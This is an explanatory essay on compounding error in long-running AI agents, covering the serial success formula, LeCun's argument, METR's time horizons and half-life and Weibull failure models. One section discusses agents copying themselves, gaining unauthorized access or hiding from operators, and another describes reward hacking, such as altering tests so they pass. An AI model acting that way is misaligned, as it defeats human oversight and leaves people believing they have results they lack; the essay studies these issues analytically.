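# Compounding errors and the reliability AI agents need to work unsupervised

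## Why small errors matter when an AI agent works alone

The more steps a task has that can each go wrong, the less likely the whole task is to succeed. This effect is called compounding error. An error rate that hardly matters in one step can make failure almost certain over thousands. This has become a practical problem for AI agents because companies now give them tasks that last hours or days, often with nobody watching.

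An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. By itself, the model only produces text. Surrounding software, known as a harness, carries out the commands in that text, returns the results to the model and prompts it for its next move. The same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks.

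A step is one decision by the agent and its result, such as opening a file, running a test or sending an email. Many tasks have no obvious number of steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. The research organisation METR bases its published "time horizons" on this measure.

An agent works unsupervised when no person checks or corrects it. The usual safeguard for a risky system is a person who reviews each action before it takes effect, but Chen and colleagues point out that this is impossible by definition when an agent runs unattended for a long time. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can often spot a bad answer at once, whereas an agent that misreads a file in its first ten minutes may build on the misreading for hours. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, warns that the harm from such early errors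 tends to appear late and to be hard to trace to its cause.

### The serial success formula

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that each step succeeds with probability $p$, and that the task succeeds only if every step does. The chance of getting through the first step is $p$. The chance of getting through the first two is $p \times p$, and each further step multiplies the result by $p$ again. So

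$$P(\text{whole task succeeds}) = p^n.$$

If an agent has an independent 99 percent chance of success at each step and every step must succeed, its chance of completing a 100-step task is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. It would fail nearly two out of three such tasks. Over 1,000 steps, its chance of success is about one in 23,000.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
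|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

We can also use the formula to find the error rate that a task of a given length allows. If $e$ is the error rate, then $p = 1 - e$. For small $e$, the chance of success falls to one half after roughly $0.69/e$ steps (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). That is about 70 steps at an error rate of 1 percent and about 700 at 0.1 percent. An even chance of success over a million steps requires an error rate of about 0.69 in a million, or one error in every 1.4 million steps. At an error rate of exactly one in a million, the chance is only 37 percent. A 99 percent chance over the same number of steps requires an error rate of about one in 100 million.

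Halving an agent's error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks it can feasibly complete. This looks discouraging if halving the error rate takes years of work, but more promising if error rates fall quickly. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step barely changes the score on a test of single steps, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

An error rate per step means little unless we know how large a step is. If we divide each step into ten smaller ones, a 99 percent success rate per step becomes about 99.9 percent per smaller step, but the task now has ten times as many steps, so its overall chance of success stays the same. Error rates from different experiments are therefore seldom directly comparable.

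### LeCun's argument about language models

The best-known use of the formula in AI is about text generation rather than agents. The usual kind of language model, called "autoregressive", writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each new token as part of the input for the next. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at New York University and Meta, argued that this method has a built-in limit. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), his slides for a talk at MIT that July, he let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. He concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". An attendee's notes from an earlier talk, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at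 Northeastern* (2023), record the same argument and a prediction that such models would have a very short shelf life.

The slide had no caveat, but in March 2024 LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back toward the truth. LeCun thought not, because developers can train a model to behave well on the questions people commonly ask, but there are so many possible questions that training misses almost all of them. By September 2025 he had added "assuming independence of errors" above the slide's formula and left the conclusion unchanged (LeCun, 2025, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*).

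The algebra is sound, and the dispute is over whether the formula describes real systems. It does so only if errors are independent, the system cannot repair them, and the task needs every step. Before the following sections test these assumptions against evidence from experiments, deployments and incidents, it helps to see how much the formula's result depends on each one.

**Errors are independent.** This means that the chance of an error at one step is the same whatever happened at the others. In practice errors may cluster. An agent might make no errors on half of its tasks and err at 2 percent of steps on the other half. Its average error rate would still be 1 percent, but it would complete 57 percent of its 100-step tasks, compared with 37 percent if errors were independent, because more of the errors would occur in runs that would have failed anyway. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025)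 similarly argues that a small fraction of tokens carry most of a passage's long-range coherence, so an error rate averaged over all tokens poorly predicts when the passage will become incoherent.

Errors may also make later errors more likely, since the model works from text that contains its own mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for this effect. The error rate at step $t$ is about $q(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $q$ is the error rate with a clean history and $c$ is how strongly earlier errors raise the later rate. With $q$ at 0.1 percent and $c$ at 0.01 (illustrative values), the rate is about 0.27 percent at step 100 and about 14 percent at step 500. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rates as moderate the evidence that errors make later ones more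 likely.

This second effect makes no difference to LeCun's formula if the other two assumptions hold. An agent that needs every step right and cannot repair mistakes has failed at its first error, however many follow. Errors that lead to more errors are a problem for agents that might otherwise have recovered.

**LeCun's argument assumes that the system cannot repair errors.** He drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as one part of it, and in a tree no path leads back to a branch once you have left it. But a text can include both a mistake and its correction, and we may well want to count that text as a correct answer. This was the main reply at the time. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter observed that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and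 finish with the right one, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. Another commenter, in the LessWrong copy of that thread, compared this with evolution and science, which also involve long chains of fallible steps but work because selection and experiment remove mistakes.

If an agent can recover from its errors, its chance of being on track can level off instead of falling toward zero. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery at each step. If an agent on track slips at 1 percent of steps and an agent off track recovers at 10 percent, the chance of finding it on track settles at $0.10/(0.10+0.01)$, about 91 percent, after the first few dozen steps and stays there however long the run lasts. If the chance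 of recovery is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers three domains where agents already do long tasks, concludes that agents fail on these tasks because they rarely catch or reverse a single early mistake, not because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark the best model correctly located only 11 percent of the errors in records of agents' work, and that attempts at self-correction sometimes made reasoning worse. Retrying can also cause problems when the agent has already acted on the world. In recovery tests, half or more of naive retries duplicated an effect, and some restored agents issued the same payment again. Models do sometimes correct themselves, so errors do not always accumulate, but I would measure recovery case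 by case before assuming that an agent will recover often enough to finish a week's work.

Some tasks need every step to be correct, but many can succeed despite a few errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines an output as acceptable if its distance from the correct one is within a set tolerance. For code, that distance could be the number of failed tests. Allowing even a few errors greatly raises the chance of success. An agent with a 1 percent error rate per step has a 37 percent chance of finishing 100 steps with no errors, but a 98 percent chance of finishing with no more than three. Three errors may be tolerable if they are clumsy sentences in a report, but not if they are wrong digits in an account number, which can send money to the wrong person.

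### Why the argument matters for loss of control

Debates about losing control of AI focus on what an agent could do against its operators' wishes, such as copying itself to outside computers or gaining access that nobody granted it. Compounding error offers some reassurance, because such actions would take many steps and the agent would have to manage them without the people who normally notice when it gets stuck. If agents are unreliable over long stretches of independent work, the agent would probably soon fail or make a mistake that revealed what it was doing.

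LeCun listed "not controllable" among these models' faults on the same slide as the formula. A contributor to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarized his position by saying that he agrees with many safety researchers that the models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are not powerful enough to be a threat.

Those who find the reassurance weak have two main replies. First, an agent that can repair its errors does not face the steep exponential decline, and improving agents' ability to repair errors in ordinary work would presumably help an agent with other aims too. Second, some harms need very little reliability, because a failed attempt has almost no consequences for the agent and it can try again. The reassurance also depends on somebody noticing the agent's mistakes. Nobody is checking during unsupervised operation, so a mistake exposes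 the agent only if it leaves a trace that a person or a monitoring system picks up in time.

Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask what a particular outcome requires of the agent. It helps to distinguish three kinds of requirement.

- **Every step must be right.** The outcome depends on an unbroken chain, as in a long calculation where one wrong line spoils the final figure. The serial success formula applies directly.
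- **One success among many attempts is enough.** An intruder who tries a thousand networks needs only one of them to open. The relevant measure is at-least-once success, written pass@k: the chance that one or more of $k$ attempts succeed. (Its opposite is every-time success, written pass^k: the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, which matters more to someone who relies on the agent every day.)
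- **No fatal error may occur over a long period.** A fatal error is one that ends the operation and that the agent cannot repair. An agent running a shop can order the wrong stock every week and stay in business, but it cannot go bankrupt even once, and an agent hiding from its operators cannot afford to be found.

For the last kind, the quantity to watch is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of time given no failure so far. It depends heavily on what we count as fatal, which isn't settled for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how to define "survival" for a long-running agent as an open research question.

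## METR's time horizons: what 50 and 80 percent success mean

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the feasible length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is a tenfold increase each year, compared with roughly three and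 a half times under METR's long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers might use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish.

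So the 3.6-month doubling time applies to work whose result a program can check. It also depends on METR's figures for how long the new tasks would take people, and Faisal notes that most of those figures are estimates. If METR systematically overestimates how long the longest tasks take, progress will look faster than it is.

### From task times to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. When it announced the paper, METR gave a reason for measuring task length that is close to the compounding argument, which was that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. METR posts its results on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains the calculation for the task suite it used in the first half of 2026.

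METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is a single, coherent, self-contained piece of work with a success criterion that a program can check. METR's typical example of a several-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

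METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks instead.

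In a note about nine months after the paper, a METR researcher who worked on it estimated that using the ordinary average instead would make the task times about 25 percent longer. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of these times. Treating an attempt that failed after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that would raise them further. The researcher thought different conventions could reasonably change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

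METR then runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Each run has limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Staff check afterwards whether these limits were high enough and whether the agent succeeded without cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Let $t$ be the time a task takes a skilled person and $h$ the agent's 50 percent horizon. METR fits a logistic curve, which we can write as

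$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

The curve has two parameters. The horizon $h$ is the task length at which it crosses 50 percent, because the exponent is zero when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ sets how fast success declines as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-\beta}$. Natural logarithms would give a different $\beta$ but the same horizons, so slopes from two texts are directly comparable only if both use the same base.

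To find the 80 percent horizon, we look for the task length at which the same curve gives 0.8. The odds there are four to one, so

$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-\ln 4/\beta} \approx h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}.$$

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added in December 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two values determine the whole curve. Its slope is about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

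| Time the task takes a skilled person | Success rate on Claude Opus 4.5's curve |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The last row extends the curve well beyond the range where METR had enough tasks to test it. Even the 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes is only a rough estimate. METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR researcher wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

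### Why the two horizons are so far apart

In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent. It corrected a statistical mistake in March, and by April its 50 percent estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." The interval was wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to determine the model's limit.

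In May METR reported a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. Naam puts the model's 80 percent horizon at about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | METR added it | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
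| Claude Opus 4.6 (before the correction) | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 |

We can't tell from this table whether the gap narrowed with Mythos Preview, because its 50 percent figure is only a lower limit. For the two Opus models, the gap is much wider than simple compounding would produce. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of every task, its 50 percent horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80 percent horizon, since $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8 \approx 3.1$. This constant-risk assumption gives the half-life model, one of several alternatives to METR's curve.

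If Claude Opus 4.5 attempts ten separate tasks that each take a human 27 minutes, with an independent 80 percent chance of success on each, it has an 11 percent chance of completing all ten. Yet on METR's curve, it has about a 51 percent chance of completing a single task that takes a human four and a half hours, which is the same total amount of human work.

One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent. Some short tasks may need something the agent can't do, and some long ones may consist of work it does easily. Averaged over such a mix, the success rate starts to fall at short task lengths and then falls slowly as tasks get longer.

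Part of the gap may also come from the method. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, METR cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a new model improves mainly on the hardest tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80 percent horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. The METR researcher described this effect and called the 80 percent horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". The Decoder noticed that Claude Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was about the same as that of older models and concluded that the model is mainly better at longer tasks. That may be right, but a flatter curve could produce the same pattern. A commenter on the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* found the gap puzzling because the two horizons had historically moved together.

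I would therefore use the 80 percent horizon as a rough guide to how much shorter a task must be for an agent to be fairly dependable. If we need an agent's failure rate on half-hour tasks, it would be better to measure it directly.

### Two common misreadings

A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. It does not measure how long an agent can run alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error. A task that takes a person a week may therefore take an agent much less time.

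An agent that can run for a long time also doesn't necessarily have a long time horizon. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, so an agent with a horizon of only a few hours could do it for weeks. But someone who needs all thousand answers to be right still faces compounding error, which time horizons don't measure.

METR's testers have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Horizons depend even more on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

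**A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, some of which the model may always complete and others it may always fail.** METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

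This greatly affects the results of repeated attempts. If every task were a coin flip, an agent with six independent attempts would succeed at least once on 98 percent of tasks and every time on fewer than 2 percent. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about one third of tasks and at least once on only about two thirds, because repeated attempts didn't help on the tasks it always failed.

| Measure | Every task a coin flip, six attempts | GPT-5 near its horizon |
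|---|---|---|
| At-least-once success | 98% | about 67% |
| Every-time success | 2% | about 33% |

GPT-5's failures on the tasks it never solved are correlated. They share a cause, such as a missing skill, so a retry mostly repeats the same failure. Someone who can tell beforehand which tasks an agent always solves could leave it unsupervised on those and keep the rest for people. An average success rate doesn't help with that sorting, because it is 50 percent for the whole mixture. Even six successes out of six do not establish high reliability, since an agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would achieve that more than half the time.

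### How scoring cheating changes a horizon

Agents sometimes get the scoring program to register a success without doing the task. An agent might, for example, alter a test so that it always passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches its records for signs of it by keyword, with language models and by hand. Several people then check the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary.

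There is no obvious right way to score a run in which the agent cheated, and the choice can change the horizon a lot. Suppose that in 100 runs on eight-hour tasks an agent solves 40 honestly, cheats in 20 and fails in 40. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 60 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if METR discards the runs with cheating. On a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, these three rules would give 50 percent horizons of about 4, 16 and 8 hours for the same behaviour.

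Counting cheating as failure makes most sense if we want to know whether someone can rely on the agent's work, because when the agent cheats, the person doesn't have the result they asked for and may believe they do. But this rule can understate the agent's ability, since the agent might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Excluding runs with cheating avoids assuming that the agent would otherwise have succeeded or failed, but the remaining runs may be unrepresentative if agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. A time horizon for a model that often cheats is therefore hard to interpret unless METR states which rule it used.

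### Does 50 percent success show anything about reliable work?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, regards unreliability as the main problem with generative AI, and thinks a graph that requires only 50 percent success "does not address reliable performance. At all." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, some commentators worried that the model had "broken" it by exhausting METR's tasks. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at an arbitrary 50 percent threshold, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80 percent and more at 95 percent.

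A METR researcher points out that a 50 percent horizon of some number of hours does not mean that we can hand over all shorter tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because a failure would do serious harm or the result is hard to check. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

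But I think "at all" is too strong a claim about the trend. If the slope $\beta$ stays the same from one model to the next, the horizons at 50, 80 and 99 percent all double together, though the 99 percent horizon starts much lower than the 50 percent one. The disagreement is about whether the slope stays the same.

METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent have been very similar. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Marcus points out that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent and that we don't know whether horizons at those success rates will keep rising.

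METR has practical reasons for not supplying the 99 percent figure:

- It would need many more tasks. The METR researcher puts the number at about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time would fail only about three of them, and with less variety the suite could miss the kind of task that trips the agent up in real use.
- The tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes it harder to time people on them reliably.
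- Almost none of the tasks could be faulty. If 2 percent were impossible because of a mistake in the scoring program, even a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and METR would have to put every model's 99 percent horizon at zero.

Extending METR's existing curve to 99 percent success gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds. I wouldn't take this number seriously, because it depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve, which METR fitted to tasks of very different lengths.

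METR's data support the conclusion that the length of checkable software tasks agents can complete about half the time has grown very quickly. The trend covers several factors of ten, so a twofold error in one model's horizon matters little to it. But the data cannot settle whether an agent is reliable enough for work that requires at least 99 percent success.

### Tasks that rarely punish a mistake

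In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls METR's tasks contrived and says the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. He argues that even the 80 percent horizons are easy to read too much into. He thinks the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers or threaten people's lives.

Part of his case comes from METR's own paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program has to be able to score every result, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, and it seldom has to use a limited resource efficiently. METR also calls its tasks "unpunishing", meaning that very few penalise mistakes heavily.

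METR scores a run by its final result. An agent can misread a file, write code that crashes, read the error message and fix the problem, and the run still counts as a full success. The time horizon therefore depends on both how often the agent makes mistakes and how often it repairs them. In work where the first mistake can't be repaired, all that matters is how often the agent makes one.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1 percent of steps, and any mistake left unrepaired ruins the task. On a 200-step task where it can repair 95 percent of its mistakes, only one step in 2,000 does lasting damage, and the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time. On a 200-step task where no mistake can be undone, it succeeds 13 percent of the time. A benchmark made up of the first kind of task would make the agent look nearly ready to work alone, and its users would discover the underlying error rate only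 when they gave it the second kind.

Two agents can also have the same horizon for different reasons. One may seldom make mistakes, while the other makes many but is good at fixing them. Only the first would be a sensible choice for sending payments or deleting old records, because mistakes there can be hard to undo.

How much this matters depends on the work. A programmer can usually undo a bad change, and a good set of tests will catch many mistakes, so METR's tasks may be a fair model of a lot of real programming. But an agent cannot take back an email it has sent to a customer. METR's own results also suggest that its tasks differ from ordinary work. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise reports an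 estimated success rate of only 46 percent on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

METR's benchmark usefully compares models on checkable tasks where they have a chance to repair their mistakes, so I think Witkin goes too far when he says it is hard to name anything of substance that it shows. To estimate how an agent would do without that chance, we would also need to know how often it makes mistakes and how many of them it repairs, and METR's horizons do not separate the two.

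## The half-life model of agent failure and its revision

METR's logistic curve describes how success rates fall as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford suggested that they might fall this way because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a skilled person would need.

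Such an agent would have a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If it completed half of all one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. With $h$ as the agent's 50 percent horizon and $t$ as the length of the task,

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The half-life model is the serial success formula with minutes in place of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Under the half-life model, that means a 1.2 percent chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human.

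Ord expected a roughly constant failure rate because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. The subtasks can differ in length and difficulty, as long as an hour of work is as risky as six ten-minute pieces in a row. The model would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing it twice. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

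### Predictions of the half-life model

To find the horizon at some other success rate $q$, we set $2^{-t/h} = q$ and take logarithms:

$$\frac{t}{h} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

This makes the 80 percent horizon about a third (0.32) as long as the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth (0.0145) as long. We can also use these ratios to calculate how long a high-reliability horizon would take to reach a length that the 50 percent horizon has already reached. The table gives this wait for METR's long-run trend and for the faster recent trend on checkable tasks.

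| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 66 months | 34 months |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. These curves have one adjustable number, while METR's logistic curves have two, and they fitted about equally well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord judged this from the charts and said that someone should do a formal statistical comparison.

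*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on a different set of problems, from a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. So the half-life model did reasonably well at moderate success rates, where most of the data are.

The half-life model fit human performance poorly. In METR's data, people completed about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks (Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, which is the value for six-hour tasks), but they completed more than 20 percent. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also noted that METR had pooled people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

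### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out. It has one more parameter than the half-life model, and we can write it as

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

When $k = 1$, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate rises as the task goes on if $k$ is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine, and falls if $k$ is below 1. Each time the length doubles, the hazard rate changes by a factor of $2^{k-1}$, so it drops by about 24 percent per doubling at $k = 0.6$ and by about 35 percent at $k = 0.37$.

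Hamilton's value of $k$ was below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives about 0.6 as the typical value for agents and 0.37 for people. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. The values changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate at every task length, but the rate fell at about the same pace as a task went on.

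The effect of $k$ is easiest to see if we hold the 50 percent horizon fixed at one hour.

| Task length | $k = 1$ (half-life model) | $k = 0.6$ (typical agent) | $k = 0.37$ (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given 50 percent horizon, a low $k$ means a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. It also accounts for the human results that the half-life model did not fit. With a 50 percent horizon of 1.5 hours and $k = 0.37$, the Weibull curve gives a 22 percent success rate on 12-hour tasks.

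On 4 February 2026 Ord wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it includes.

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, humanlike $k$, because its 50 percent horizon was very long but its 80 percent horizon was only average. A Weibull curve through the two horizons METR published for it would have a $k$ of about 0.48. Yet Hamilton's fit to the individual task results gave a value similar to those of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise in the data.

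### How failures on easy tasks distort the fit

Work that METR published in March 2026 suggests another possible reason. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. The fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9 percent chance of success and the agent fails, the penalty is about as large as for ten failures on tasks where the curve gave 50 percent. The fit reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which tends to raise the 50 percent horizon and lower the 80 percent one.

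METR demonstrated the effect by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

METR then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the data, including the Weibull curve, a logistic curve with the same slope for all models, and a logistic curve capped at 99.5 percent. Estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon and about 2 for its 80 percent horizon. To see which method predicted best, METR repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, and compared the curve's predictions with the results on the missing family.

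The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, with the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions close behind. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that a shared slope predicted better than separate slopes. This lends some support to METR's expectation, which Marcus doubts, that horizons at higher success rates will grow as fast as the 50 percent one. But a shared slope would also predict better if the slopes differed and METR had too few tasks to estimate them accurately.

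Errors in the human task times are another problem. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. When METR tried to adjust for these errors, the choice between the logistic and Weibull curves made little difference to Opus 4.6's horizons at the 50 and 80 percent success rates. The 50 percent horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes with the logistic curve and 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull, and the 80 percent horizon was 1 hour 16 minutes with the logistic and 1 hour 14 minutes with the Weibull.

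### Extrapolating to 99 percent

The choice of model matters a lot outside the middle of the range. A hypothetical agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would be not far from the figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The logistic and Weibull curves below both pass through these two points. The half-life model has only one adjustable number, so it matches the first point and misses the second.

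| Extrapolated from the same agent | Half-life model | Logistic curve | Weibull curve ($k = 0.69$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 99% horizon | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 0.1% | 12.5% | 3% |

The last two rows are extrapolations beyond any measurement. METR's suite in March had no task longer than 30 hours, so a task of 160 hours, or four working weeks, is far outside its range. For a task that long, the curves' predictions differ by a factor of more than 100, even though they give the agent the same 50 percent horizon.

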